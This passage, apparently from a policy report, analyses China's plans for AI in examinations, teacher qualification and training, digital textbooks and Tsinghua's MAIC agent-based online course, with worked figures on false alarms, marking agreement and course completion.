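The tool in Utah was meant to help teachers and did not need cameras or images of pupils' faces. Yunnan could do something similar by sending the analysis only to the teacher and deleting the recording after a few weeks. If headteachers and county officials also see the scores, teachers will have good reason to raise them by asking more questions like "Is that clear?"

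The safety case depends more on where the cameras are. A camera at the school gate or on a staircase can show a stranger, a fight or a dangerous crowd. A classroom camera adds less protection during lessons because an adult is already in the room, and it records the children for much more of the day. Cameras used to detect cheating in examination halls are easier to defend because they run for a few hours and every candidate knows their purpose.

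## AI in setting, invigilating and marking examinations

Measure 8 of the plan covers examinations in one sentence, in which the Chinese Ministry of Education and its four partners promote AI for writing questions, assembling papers, invigilating and marking. The English edition translates the first of these as "essay topic generation", but the Chinese term, 命题, covers exam questions of every kind. They do not name any examination, so the sentence applies equally to a school test and the gaokao. They also do not set a standard of accuracy or explain what a candidate can do about a mistake.

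Exam authorities have adopted the four uses very unevenly. During the gaokao of June 2026, they used AI to monitor candidates in several provinces and to check the work of human markers in some. The ministry showed the same priorities in its January instructions for that year's university admissions, which called for smart patrols of exam rooms, upgraded security gates and stronger jamming of radio signals, but did not mention AI for writing questions or marking.

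### Writing questions

The simplest question generators work from templates. The equation 9 − (x − 4) = 3, from the invented pupil Lin's homework, has the form a − (x − b) = c, so its solution is a + b − c. A program can produce thousands of versions by choosing new numbers and discarding any equation with an awkward answer. For multiple-choice questions, it can also include a − b − c, the result of Lin's mistake with the minus sign, as a tempting wrong option.

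A large model can write questions that no template covers. The examiner specifies the topic, skill and number of marks, and may supply a text or data. The model then drafts a question, an answer and a marking scheme. To catch mistakes, a second program should solve the question several times without access to the answer. If its solutions differ, the question may be ambiguous or wrong. Another program can search past papers and textbooks for questions that are too similar. Human examiners decide what to keep.

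Estimating a question's difficulty is harder. Chinese examiners usually express it as the average share of the marks candidates earn, so 0.8 means an easy question and 0.3 a hard one. The best way to find this number is to try the question on pupils, but for the gaokao that would risk leaking it. Software can instead estimate the number from similar past questions or by simulating pupils. A common formula, the Rasch model, places a pupil's ability θ and a question's difficulty b on the same scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)). A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and a pupil one unit stronger has a 73 per cent chance. Averaging these chances over the expected candidates gives the predicted share of marks.

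The result is accurate only if the estimate of b is accurate. The best large models can now solve almost any school question, so a model's success on a question is a poor guide to how hard an 18-year-old will find it.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. The May 2025 rules already forbid teachers from entering exam questions into AI tools, and gaokao examiners would need a model running on computers with no outside connection. Another risk is that some mock papers could closely resemble the real one if examiners and tutoring companies used similar models with similar instructions.

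Tutoring companies already advertise AI predictions of exam questions. On 2 June 2026 the education ministry warned families about claims that "AI predicts exam questions", according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Wang Yuxin, a final-year pupil in Tianjin, told the agency that examiners design the questions to prevent question-spotting. Some sellers don't use AI. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), Global Times reported that police in Jiangxi had dealt with a suspect who tried to sell fake "leaked" papers for 2,000 yuan each.

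### Assembling a paper

Examiners first write a specification that sets the paper's topics, skills, total marks, time limit and intended difficulty. Software then searches for a set of questions that meets it. For example, the specification for a hypothetical short test might require three ten-mark questions, one each on algebra, geometry and statistics, with an average difficulty of 0.60 and a time limit of 30 minutes.

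| Question | Difficulty | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra A | 0.80 | 6 |
| Algebra B | 0.55 | 10 |
| Geometry A | 0.40 | 15 |
| Geometry B | 0.65 | 10 |
| Statistics A | 0.60 | 8 |
| Statistics B | 0.75 | 7 |

Two of the eight possible tests meet the specification. One has Algebra A, Geometry A and Statistics A, and takes 29 minutes. The other has Algebra B, Geometry B and Statistics A, and takes 28 minutes. The first separates pupils over a wide range of ability, while the second ranks those in the middle more finely. The gaokao's examiners would prefer the first, because the exam has to select for both elite universities and vocational colleges. Their specification should therefore include the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

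An exam paper with 20 places and 100 candidate questions for each has 10⁴⁰ possible versions. Programs therefore use integer programming, a mathematical method that finds the best combination without trying them all. This part of measure 8 is the least controversial because examiners can check the finished paper against the specification in an afternoon.

### Cameras in the exam room

AI invigilation software detects people and their postures much as the lesson-analysis systems do, but it also has to detect objects such as phones. Xu, Lu and Xu (2025), in *Cheating recognition in examination halls based on improved YOLOv8*, combined an object detector with further stages of analysis because they considered a single method inadequate for the varied conditions of exam halls. One image rarely proves cheating, so the software also has to track movements over time. It might raise an alert if a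 candidate's head stays turned towards a neighbour for more than a few seconds.

*高考硬核防作弊* (2026), an article on the trade site RFID World, gives the most detailed list of what such systems detect. One supplier, 千视通 (Qianshitong), has more than 40 algorithms for exams. They detect candidates who start early, turn their heads, pick up suspicious objects or bend down with their hands under the desk. They also detect raised hands, which usually mean that a candidate needs more paper. The software also monitors the invigilators, for example by checking that at least two are in the room. According to the article, alerts arrive within half a second and have two levels, orange and red. The article promotes the supplier's products and does not give an error rate.

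A person makes the final decision. The state broadcaster CCTV reported on the eve of the 2026 gaokao that when the software detects abnormal behaviour, it extracts the video from just before and after, and a reviewer checks the clip. IT之家's *2026年全国高考今日开考，多地启用AI智能巡查系统严防考试作弊* (2026) gives whispering and leafing through notes as examples of such behaviour.

| Place | Gaokao | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
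| Benxi, Liaoning | 2025 | Every exam room |
| Yangjiang, Guangdong | 2025 | All 15 exam sites |
| Hubei | 2025 | AI patrols in the province |
| Jiangxi | 2025 and 2026 | Real-time patrols; the province had 17,215 rooms in 2026 |
| Guangzhou | 2026 | All 2,448 rooms, with people also watching online |
| Hainan | 2026 | Full coverage |

*AI helps keep candidates safe, honest* (China Daily, 2025) gives the figures for Benxi, and Xinhua gives those for Yangjiang. *Real-time AI surveillance targets college entrance exam cheating* (Zhao, 2025) covers Hubei and Jiangxi's first year. For 2026, *江西五部门发布2026年高考温馨提示 今年继续实行考场AI智能实时巡查* (曹 and 程, 2026) gives Jiangxi's figures, *广州2448个高考考场实现AI探头全覆盖* (新闻日日睇, 2026) gives Guangzhou's, and a China News Service report gives Hainan's. RFID World reports that Yangjiang and Qingdao also use AI patrols for the zhongkao.

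In its January notice, the ministry only tells localities to promote AI invigilation, although the trade site describes it as mandatory. The reports on Jiangxi, Guangzhou and Hainan describe coverage, but not how many alerts the software raised or how many were right. In Jiangxi, officials also review recordings from the whole province after the exam, so they may still catch cheats the software missed.

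### Why most alerts could be wrong

Visible cheating is probably much rarer than mental-health problems, so false alarms are even harder to avoid in invigilation than in screening pupils. Suppose that 500,000 candidates sit a paper, slightly more than the 474,900 who took the June exam in Jiangxi. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 500 of them cheat in a way that a camera can see and that the software catches 90 per cent of those 500.

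| Honest candidates wrongly flagged | False alarms | Cheats flagged | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,995 | 450 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 50 | 450 | 10% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first system as 99 per cent accurate, although eleven out of twelve alerts would be wrong. Even that system is harder to build than it sounds, because the software has to judge each candidate repeatedly. If it wrongly flags an honest candidate in one minute out of 10,000, it will flag about 1.5 per cent of honest candidates during the gaokao's 150-minute Chinese paper.

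Checking the alerts would not be expensive. At a minute per clip, 37 people could review all 5,445 alerts during the exam. But reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all, or may trust the software when a clip is unclear. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, 50 honest candidates would be accused of cheating. Candidates with tics or a condition that makes them move a lot would be more likely to be wrongly accused.

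Under the national rules on exam violations, the authorities can cancel a cheating candidate's results in every subject. Candidates may state their case before the decision and ask the next higher exam authority to review it afterwards. To defend themselves, they would need the full recording, since a clip of a few seconds may leave out the reason for a movement, such as a dropped pen.

The cameras may still be worth having, because candidates who know that software is monitoring them may not try to cheat. To measure this effect, the authorities would have to compare cheating in similar places with and without the software, reviewing the recordings from both in the same way.

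### Chatbots during exam hours

Cameras are less useful against someone who gets answers from outside the room. In 2021 a candidate in Hubei photographed the exam paper with a phone. A chatbot can now solve a photographed question in seconds, and smart glasses can take the picture without an obvious movement. Under the ministry's rules for 2026, bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the exam room counts as cheating even if the candidate never uses them. Invigilators also inspected ordinary-looking glasses at the door.

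AI companies add another barrier by switching off functions during the exam. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) describes the 2025 restrictions, which the companies repeated in 2026. *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (City News Service, 2026) gives the details.

| Service | Restriction in 2025 | Company's statement in May 2026 |
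|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Refused exam questions but recognised landscape photos | Would suspend solving problems from photos |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Would not analyse or summarise images | Expected to continue the policy |
| Tongyi (Alibaba) | Closed photo-based problem-solving but recognised other images | None reported |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Closed its question-and-answer service but recognised images | None reported |
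| Kimi (Moonshot) | Rejected every image | None reported |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | None reported | Had received no instruction to restrict services |

A blanket shutdown is easier to enforce but affects more people. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that some university students could not use tools they needed. Doubao's filter is more convenient, but it has to distinguish exam questions from other pictures of text.

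It is not clear who ordered the restrictions. ByteDance, Baidu and iFLYTEK all said on 26 May 2026 that they had no official instructions yet. Three days later, CCTV reported that all the main platforms would restrict exam-related functions, as would homework apps, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). Some internet users questioned the need for the restrictions when exam security was already so strict, while others thought hidden devices and fast AI had made them unavoidable.

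The restrictions probably stop casual cheats but not organised groups. Alibaba lets anyone download versions of Qwen, so an accomplice outside the exam room could run one on a private computer, where no company can switch it off. Against such groups, the candidate's device and its radio signal are better targets than the chatbot.

### How people mark the gaokao, and AI checks them

On 5 June 2026, China's official rumour-refuting platform denied that AI would mark the gaokao in Guangdong. It said, in a statement carried by Xinhua, that people had confused AI patrols with AI marking, and that the province used AI only for patrols and alerts. Twelve days later, Gao Lei, deputy head of the provincial exam authority, told journalists that AI was also helping to check the quality of marking, according to China Youth Daily. The platform was right that teachers award the marks for written answers,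 but it understated how the province uses AI.

Machines have long scored the multiple-choice questions. For written answers, each marker sees a scanned image of a single answer, without the candidate's name or the rest of the paper. Xinhua described the procedure in Guizhou:

1. Two people mark the answer independently. If their marks are close enough, the candidate gets the average.
2. If not, a third person marks it, and the system averages the two closest marks.
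3. If even those are too far apart, a panel of experts decides.

Suppose an essay is worth 60 marks and two markers may differ by at most five (an invented figure). Marks of 42 and 45 are averaged to 43.5, but marks of 36 and 48 require a third marker. If the third mark is 46, it is averaged with the 48 to give 47. If it is 42, it differs from both earlier marks by more than five, so the essay goes to the panel. Jiangsu has used the same sequence for years and added AI quality checks in 2026, according to *“四评制”确保公正 全省2700多名评卷员为高考“加分”* (杨, 王 and 程, 2026).

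Li Ya of Southwest University in Chongqing told Xinhua that the system tracks each marker's scores and compares them with the marker's earlier scores and with colleagues' scores. This works because the computer distributes the answers at random. If essay marks typically vary by six points and a teacher has marked 400 essays, chance alone should move that teacher's average by only about 0.3 points. An average two points below everyone else's would show that the teacher is too strict. Guangdong also tests markers at intervals with sample answers, and only those who pass may continue.

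These checks are a sensible use of AI, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a supervisor's time and does not change any candidate's mark. But they do little to reduce the number of people needed. In 2026 Guangdong used 6,197 markers, Shandong more than 3,700 and Jiangsu more than 2,700. Only machine marking would cut these numbers substantially, which makes it the most tempting part of measure 8. Jiangsu has for years used software to score spoken English in a test for junior high pupils.

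### Can software mark a Chinese essay?

To mark a handwritten essay, software first has to turn the handwriting into text. Older programs then measured features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and used teacher-marked essays to learn how much each feature should count. A large language model works from the marking rules and a few marked examples, and can give separate marks for content, structure and language. Mathematics is not necessarily easier to mark, because a problem can have many solutions. Markers in Tianjin found more than ten ways of solving one problem in the 2026 paper and wrote a marking scheme for each.

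Researchers usually compare machine and human marks with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the average squared difference between the two sets of marks with the average expected if the marks were paired at random. If these averages are 10 and 40, kappa is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. A perfect match gives 1. Simple agreement is a worse measure because most essays get middling marks. A program that gave every essay 44 out of 60 might come within five marks of the teacher most of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

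*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) explains that, by common standards, a kappa (a measure of agreement between markers) above 0.70 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is strong. Large language models do not reliably meet these standards. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of 65 studies, found that most measures of agreement lay between 0.30 and 0.80. The human marks used as the benchmark are also imperfect, because human markers disagree with one another.

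*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two trained people with seven AI markers on stories and emails from the AP Chinese exam, which American high school pupils take. The human marks were more reliable overall, but combining human and AI marks improved reliability, which supports using AI as an additional marker. The evidence is weaker for the gaokao, whose candidates are mostly native speakers and write a much longer essay.

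Good average agreement can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, studied two American exams, the TOEFL and the GRE. The scoring program agreed well with human markers for most groups, but it gave noticeably higher marks than they did to test-takers from mainland China. Later research linked this partly to long essays with memorised passages. Pupils who can afford coaching would soon learn to write in whatever way gets high marks from the software.

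Double marking might not catch such a bias. If software replaced one of the two markers and gave formulaic essays four points too many, the two marks would often still differ by no more than the permitted five points. No third marker would then look at the essay, and the candidate would gain two points, which in a populous province can move them past thousands of others.

In measure 16, the five bodies warn against academic misconduct and exam-oriented "rat races". This covers part of the danger, but they do not apply the warning to the exam tools in measure 8. People's Daily Online reported in July 2026 that companies were already selling essay-marking apps and promising "precise" improvements in marks. If software helped to mark the gaokao, families would want to practise with a similar program.

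Appeals would need to change as well. Gaokao candidates can ask for their result to be checked, but officials normally look only for unmarked answers and addition errors, and do not re-mark the essay. That is defensible when two teachers have read the essay independently. If software supplied one of the marks, candidates should be able to have a second teacher read the essay. The authority should also record the program's version and instructions so that, if an appeal reveals an error, it can find every other essay with the same error.

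## AI in the qualification and training of teachers

Measure 5 of the plan would add AI to the teacher qualification exam. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the four other bodies also want a standard for teachers' AI literacy, training for every teacher based on their post, and large-scale tests of what teachers can do. They want teacher-training degrees to cover AI, and the national and provincial teaching awards to include projects that use it.

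According to Zou, the standard comes first, followed by training and testing for different levels and roles. Zou writes that the exam will include "AI knowledge", but the Chinese text has only "AI" (人工智能), which could equally mean the ability to plan a lesson using AI.

### How a person becomes a teacher

To enter the profession, teachers must pass the qualification exam or have an exemption. Future kindergarten and primary teachers sit two written papers, and most future secondary teachers sit three. The first covers professional ethics, education law, general culture and basic skills, the second covers teaching and learning, and the third covers the candidate's subject.

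Candidates who pass the written papers go on to an interview. They usually have 20 minutes to prepare a lesson and 20 minutes with the examiners, including a trial lesson of about ten minutes without pupils. A pass in one written paper is valid for two years (赵, 2026, *9月12日开考！湖南发布2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试公告*). Those who pass everything receive proof of this, which is valid for three years and which they need to apply for the teaching certificate.

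Many graduates of teacher-training degrees can skip the national exam. Under reforms of 2020 and 2022, approved universities test their own students' teaching ability, and those who pass are exempt, according to Heilongjiang's exam authority. Questions about AI in the national exam would therefore miss many of the people who train longest for the job, unless the universities changed their tests as well.

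| Step | What happens now | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-training degree | Courses, teaching practice, often a test by the university | Courses and the university's test |
| Written exam | Two or three papers | Questions on basic skills or classroom cases |
| Interview | Lesson preparation, trial lesson, questions | A lesson that starts from AI-generated material |
| Certificate | Check of exam results, education, spoken Chinese and health | Proof of an AI course |
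| Periodic registration | Every five years, with at least 360 hours of training in between | AI courses as part of those hours |

Only the last of these steps affects people who already teach. China had about 10.7 million teachers in compulsory schooling and 2.2 million in ordinary senior high schools in 2023, and most of those who will be teaching in 2030 already have their certificates. Recruitment is also shrinking in some of the places that most need teachers. The special-post programme, which sends graduates to rural schools in central and western China, planned to hire 52,300 people in 2023 but, according to China National Radio, only 8,954 in 2026. The exam can set expectations for new teachers, but most of the improvement in teachers' AI skills before 2030 will have to come from training.

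### The exam has probably not changed yet

The first written exam after the plan's usual registration period took place on 12 September 2026, with interviews on 5 and 6 December. According to 福建省教育考试院's *笔试成绩11月6日发布！2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试最新公告* (2026), which does not mention AI, the interviews still follow the trial exam standard and trial syllabus. Examiners assess professional ethics, composure, appearance, speech and thinking, and the ability to design, teach and evaluate a lesson.

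Candidates for the 2026 teacher qualification exam probably needed no particular knowledge of AI to pass. Inner Mongolia's exam notice cites a letter on the 2026 exams that the ministry's exam authority had numbered in 2025, before the plan existed. In November 2026, China National Radio still described adding AI to the exam as an aim of the plan.

The obvious place for AI in the existing syllabus is under "information processing" in the first paper, which includes searching for information, analysing data and making slides. The paper usually has a couple of multiple-choice questions on office software, worth about four of the 150 marks. The ministry could add AI to the exam by replacing a spreadsheet question with one about chatbots, but this would hardly change who becomes a teacher.

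A practical task would be harder to add to the written exam. Candidates write on paper answer sheets, and Shanghai's exam authority bans calculators, scrap paper and, as in the gaokao, smart devices. Candidates could not use an AI tool under these conditions. But examiners could print an AI system's answer in the question paper and ask candidates to find what is wrong with it.

### Earlier standards and guidance

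China has had a national standard for teachers' digital literacy since 2022. It covers five areas: awareness of digital technology, knowledge and skills, use in teaching, social responsibility and professional development. It treats AI as one of several digital technologies. The ministry's notice is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the standard does not cover generative AI tools of that kind.

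In November 2025 an expert committee under the ministry issued guidance on teachers' use of generative AI. It describes situations in which teachers might use the technology and gives 18 examples of conduct that requires careful judgement. The organisers of a 2026 call for teaching cases asked teachers to choose one of these examples and compare proper with improper use. Such comparisons are closer to a teacher's daily work than a list of definitions, and the cases could later be used as material for tests.

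Xiamen's education bureau published its own list of uses for AI in February 2026. To draft a lesson plan, for example, a teacher gives the AI system the topic, the textbook content, information about the class and a preferred teaching method. The bureau also suggests using generative AI to analyse data on pupils' interests, prior knowledge and ways of thinking. For this, teachers need to know how to comply with the May 2025 ban on entering personal data, as well as how to write a good prompt. Jin Wenyang, a teacher in Tianjin, told China National Radio about removing identifying details before giving such data to an AI agent.

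Some specialist bodies are setting out AI skills for teachers ahead of a national standard. In February 2026, an association for research in Chinese medicine circulated a draft standard for teachers in its field. Since the plan was released, a ministry advisory committee has revised its AI guide for vocational colleges, which includes a part on teachers' competence in teaching with AI. If every field writes its own standard, a teacher who changes jobs may have to prove the same skills twice. A common national core with additions for each field would avoid this.

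UNESCO's AI competency framework for teachers, published in 2024, is one model for such a core. It has 15 competencies at three levels, ranging from a basic understanding of AI to creating new ways of using it. Similar levels would suit measure 5, since a village teacher with one shared computer and the head of a school's computing department need different training.

### Training every teacher

The ministry launched AI literacy training for all teachers and an AI section on the national platform on 10 October 2026. At the first session, teachers, headteachers and local education officials demonstrated uses of AI in lesson preparation, teaching, assessment, research on teaching and school management, according to state television. The reports of the launch mention no national standard, so the ministry seems to have started the training before deciding what teachers should be able to do by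 the end.

Teachers can study alone online or attend organised courses. The National Training Programme, the ministry's main scheme for working teachers, provides model courses, and provinces, cities, counties and schools pass the training on. The ministry also plans to develop 10,000 "AI literacy pioneers" who will help their colleagues.

China has about 13 million primary and secondary school teachers, or 1,300 for every pioneer. If each pioneer trained 36 colleagues and each of those trained another 36, two rounds would reach them all. But about 97 per cent would learn from someone who had only just taken the course. Training passed on this way spreads a simple message quickly but is less good at teaching judgement, such as recognising when an AI-generated exercise is too hard for a particular class.

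Online courses avoid this problem because everyone can watch the best instructor, and the national platform has already attracted more than ten million teachers to a single holiday training programme. But a teacher can leave a video running while marking homework. The October reports do not give the number of training hours or of teachers who have finished, and they mention no final test. It is therefore unclear whether "full coverage" means that all teachers can use AI sensibly or only that they all have accounts.

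Many teachers almost certainly need help with AI. In April 2026 an alliance of universities for AI and big data wrote that some teachers were still beginners with no clear idea how to use AI even for basic tasks such as analysing pupils' results. Wang Lei, head of the ministry's department of teacher affairs, said in September that the biggest obstacle for many teachers was psychological, because they saw AI either as a monster or as something impossibly advanced. Neither gave a sample or a percentage, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

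Two teachers quoted by Guangming Daily in November were reluctant to use AI for quite different reasons. One, an older teacher, found learning about it too much trouble. Simpler tools and some free time would help. The other worried that lessons would lose their style and spark if teachers kept adjusting them to AI's standardised suggestions. This second objection is a judgement about teaching, and it may be right. A good course would let teachers reject AI for a particular lesson and explain why, without treating the refusal as a lack of AI literacy.

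Wang told reporters, including one from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that the ministry plans to give digital and AI skills more attention in teacher-training courses. Newly hired teachers would also spend time at well-run schools. These placements could be the most useful part of the reform, because beginners would see how experienced teachers use AI tools in real lessons and when they choose not to use them.

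### Knowing about AI and teaching with it

An obvious objection to an AI exam for teachers is that it would test their knowledge of the technology and not their ability to teach with it. Wang's own remarks to Science and Technology Daily support this objection. He said that what matters is whether teachers can make technology serve pupils' development and individual needs, not how much technology they understand.

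A separate exam for university teachers in Shandong shows how easily tests can end up focusing on memorised facts. One of its papers covers ethics, education law, university teaching and modern educational technology. Candidates have 70 minutes to answer 140 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to Shandong's education department. That leaves 30 seconds per question, which is long enough to check whether candidates recognise a definition but too short to check whether they can improve a lesson.

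The five bodies plan to build "contextualised" tests, in which teachers respond to a classroom situation, using AI-based tools and tasks of increasing difficulty. They encourage localities and schools to test teachers on a large scale and use the results to choose further training. To take an invented example, such a test could differ from an ordinary exam by asking teachers to respond to an AI-drafted science lesson that wrongly says summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

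| Form of test | Task | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the definition of an AI "hallucination" | The teacher knows the term |
| Classroom situation | Find the error in the lesson plan and decide what to do with it | The teacher can check AI output and plan around it |
| Trial lesson | Teach pupils why the explanation is wrong | The teacher can turn the error into learning |

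The second task requires the teacher to know that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. Much of what people call AI literacy is knowledge of the subject, and a teacher who lacks this knowledge will miss the error no matter how many AI courses they have taken.

Tests based on situations are better suited to the purpose, but they cannot replace watching someone teach. In a review of research on many occupations, McDaniel and colleagues (2007) found a correlation of about 0.26 between scores on such tests and performance at work. The tests are therefore useful, but they account for only about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. People may know the best answer and still act differently in front of a class of 45.

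The plan proposes these tests for teachers in general, but it mentions the qualification exam separately and doesn't call for classroom situations in it. The exam could still include them. In the interview, examiners could give candidates a flawed AI-generated lesson plan during the preparation time, then ask them to teach an improved version and explain their changes. This would need no devices and little extra time, though examiners would need common rules for scoring the answers.

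A few knowledge questions would still be useful, because teachers who do not know that chatbots invent facts may not think to check their answers. Such questions are also cheap to mark, which matters for an exam that had more than 11 million registrations in 2021. But they should be the smaller part of the AI assessment. The Ministry of Education already prefers practical tasks to new exam targets for pupils, and it would be odd to give their teachers a less demanding kind of test.

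How officials use the results will matter as much as the form of the test. Teachers have little reason to cheat if a low score leads to a suitable course, but they will rehearse for the test if the score affects promotion, just as pupils would for an entrance exam on AI.

Competitions come closer to real teaching. In Fujian's 2026 contest for vocational teachers, teams of three or four have to design and teach lessons with suitable use of digital technology and AI, meet their teaching goals and reflect on the result. But the teachers who enter are likely to be among the keenest, and they can spend weeks polishing a lesson.

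The national teaching awards require longer-term evidence. Under the 2026 rules for school education, a second-class prize requires at least two years of use in schools, a first-class prize four and the top prize six. These requirements help prevent the awards from rewarding short-lived enthusiasm, but they also make the awards a slow incentive. The awards normally take place every four years, so a project that began after the plan would have to wait until about 2030, and would still not have been in use long enough for the top prize.

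## Digital textbooks, smart online courses and virtual experiments

Measure 12 of the plan covers materials and places for AI-supported teaching. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its four partners want pilot digital textbooks, more virtual experiments and a new generation of "smart MOOCs". A MOOC, or massive open online course, consists mostly of recorded lectures and is open to anyone. The five bodies also list "future classrooms", "future schools", "future learning centers" and "future practical training centers", which are meant to bring AI into everyday teaching. They do not define any of these or say how many they want.

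### What makes a textbook digital

The national platform already offers free electronic copies of school textbooks, which show the printed pages on a screen. National standards from 2022 define a digital textbook as an electronic book for teaching that is based on an approved textbook for a national course and adds resources and tools. An AI textbook also responds to what the pupil does. The table uses the equation 9 − (x − 4) = 3, which Lin, the invented grade 7 pupil, got wrong.

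| Kind | What Lin gets | What officials have to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic copy | The printed page | Nothing new |
| Digital textbook | A video about brackets and an exercise that marks itself | A fixed set of additions |
| AI textbook | An explanation of Lin's own mistake and an exercise to match | Explanations that nobody can list in advance |

Chinese digital textbooks are quickly moving towards AI textbooks, according to Jin Mulan and colleagues (2026), who studied the country's policies on them. This shift makes textbooks harder to approve, and approval matters a great deal in China. Li Linhuo and Shen Pingxia (2026), of Shaanxi Normal University, describe textbooks as an expression of the state's will and want firmer state control over digital ones.

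Under the education ministry's 2019 rules for school textbooks, the state organises the writing of politics, Chinese and history books, and every school uses the same edition. In other national subjects, qualified publishers write competing books, and experts working for the central authorities review them. Provincial education departments approve books for local courses. AI is a local course under measure 1, so a digital textbook for AI lessons would normally need only provincial approval, while one for mathematics would have to build on a centrally approved book. Publishers also need a licence to publish online.

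Reviewers can read every page of a printed textbook, but they cannot check every explanation from an AI textbook that could answer each pupil differently. One solution would be to approve the fixed text and exercises as the textbook and test the AI tutor separately as a teaching aid. A textbook that primary pupils take home would need prepared explanations anyway, because a May 2025 rule bans them from using open-ended AI alone.

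### The pilots so far

The plan does not name the subjects or grades for its pilots, and the ministry is still working out what it wants. In its 2026 guide to textbook research projects, it asks researchers to analyse the core features and functions of digital textbooks for schools. A separate project covers general AI education from primary school to university and includes developing pilot digital textbooks.

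Some provinces and colleges have already started on digital textbooks. Guangdong has supplied digital versions of national textbooks to its primary and junior high schools since about 2020. Harbin Institute of Technology's textbook projects for 2026 include a digital textbook on communication circuits. Jiang Jing, who teaches at a vocational college in Jiangsu, has described a digital textbook on cost accounting.

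Digital textbooks may go unused even where they are available. Wang Wenliang (2026), of Lanzhou Bowen College of Science and Technology, found that digital textbooks at ordinary universities often fit their courses badly, that teachers and students are slow to accept them, and that technical and institutional support is weak. Schools have another reason for caution, because a class cannot skip a chapter that fails to load if the exam covers it.

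### Tsinghua's course with AI classmates

The plan does not define a smart MOOC either. Frontiers of Digital Education, a journal that is preparing a special issue on the subject, lists several forms, including courses with digital lecturers, courses in virtual reality and courses run by AI agents. The best-documented example of the last kind is MAIC (Massive AI-empowered Course), a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From MOOC to MAIC*, explain how it turns a set of slides into a course:

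1. The lecturer uploads the slides. A model that can read images describes each slide and arranges the main ideas in a tree.
2. Another model writes the lecture, taking earlier slides into account. Markers in the script tell the system when to change slides, read aloud or ask a question.
3. The lecturer checks and corrects the result.
4. The lecturer can add further reading, which the system cuts into passages. Before answering a question, an agent looks up the relevant passages.
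5. During the lesson, a hidden manager agent follows the conversation and decides which agent speaks next. If the student stays silent for a set time, the lesson continues.

The student is the only human in a class with an AI teacher, an AI teaching assistant, and AI classmates that take notes, ask questions, think aloud or liven up the discussion. The student can interrupt at any time, for example to ask for a simpler explanation or to return to the previous slide.

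Raters gave the AI-written scripts an average of 4.00 out of 5, against 3.86 for scripts by human teachers. The scoring somewhat favoured the AI because it rewarded staying close to the slides, and human lecturers tend to digress. Students rated the AI teacher at 4.12 for explaining the course's goals but only 3.51 for helping them understand their strengths and weaknesses. Yu and colleagues suspect the second score was lower because every student heard the same script.

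Many students also preferred a "continuous mode", in which the agents talk from start to finish without student input, much like the recorded lecture the course was meant to replace. One student complained that the interactive mode required a response after almost every sentence and that the AI had once ignored what the student said.

### How many finish, and what they learn

The pilot involved more than 500 students on two courses. By 2025 the system had more than 3,000 students, according to *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that 110 of 186 students finished all six chapters of a course on artificial general intelligence. *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also reports 110 finishers on the same course, but out of 312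 who enrolled. The two papers probably describe the same students, so the completion rate depends on who is counted as having started.

| Starting point | Students | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 312 | 35% |
| Took part, by Wang and colleagues' count | 186 | 59% |
| Finished at least one chapter | 152 | 72% |

Even the lowest of these figures compares well with ordinary MOOCs, where Wang and colleagues put the dropout rate at over 95 per cent, but the students are different. Anyone can join a MOOC with a click, without committing to finish it, while these students were volunteers at an elite university taking a course on a fashionable subject. A fair comparison would give half of a similar group the same lectures as ordinary videos.

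Of the 76 students who dropped out, 56 had finished no more than one chapter. Wang and colleagues tried to bring such students back with emails that an AI system wrote from their earlier conversations. Logins rose from 14 in the three days before the emails to 25 in the three days after. Eight of the students who logged in had received an email, and they had been away for an average of 53 days. The emails probably brought some of them back, but the researchers had no comparison group and do not report whether these students finished the course.

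The best test of learning is a randomised trial, *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 140 students from Beijing universities to a human teacher, to recorded lectures with a separate chatbot, or to MAIC. All three groups had the same slides and script, and the AI spoke with a copy of the teacher's voice. The MAIC group felt more in control of their learning, asked more questions and finished sooner.

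The evidence that the MAIC group learned more is weaker than the paper's title implies. The abstract reports that students who felt more in control did better on the final test, but not that the MAIC group had a higher average score. Capable students may feel in control and score well whoever teaches them. The trial also covered only two modules, so it could not show the delayed losses that other Tsinghua research found among students with an AI study companion. The time saved is still useful if students learn as much.

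The Tsinghua team has released the software as open source, so other institutions can run their own trials. The latest version of *OpenMAIC* (2026), dated 24 November, also works on phones.

### A virtual circuit and a real one

In one experiment in the junior high physics curriculum, pupils find out how the current through a resistor depends on the voltage across it. In a virtual version, they drag a battery, a resistor and two meters onto the screen and connect them. If the resistor is marked 5 ohms, the simulation gives the values in the middle column, while a pupil using real equipment with a slightly loose clip might get those in the right column.

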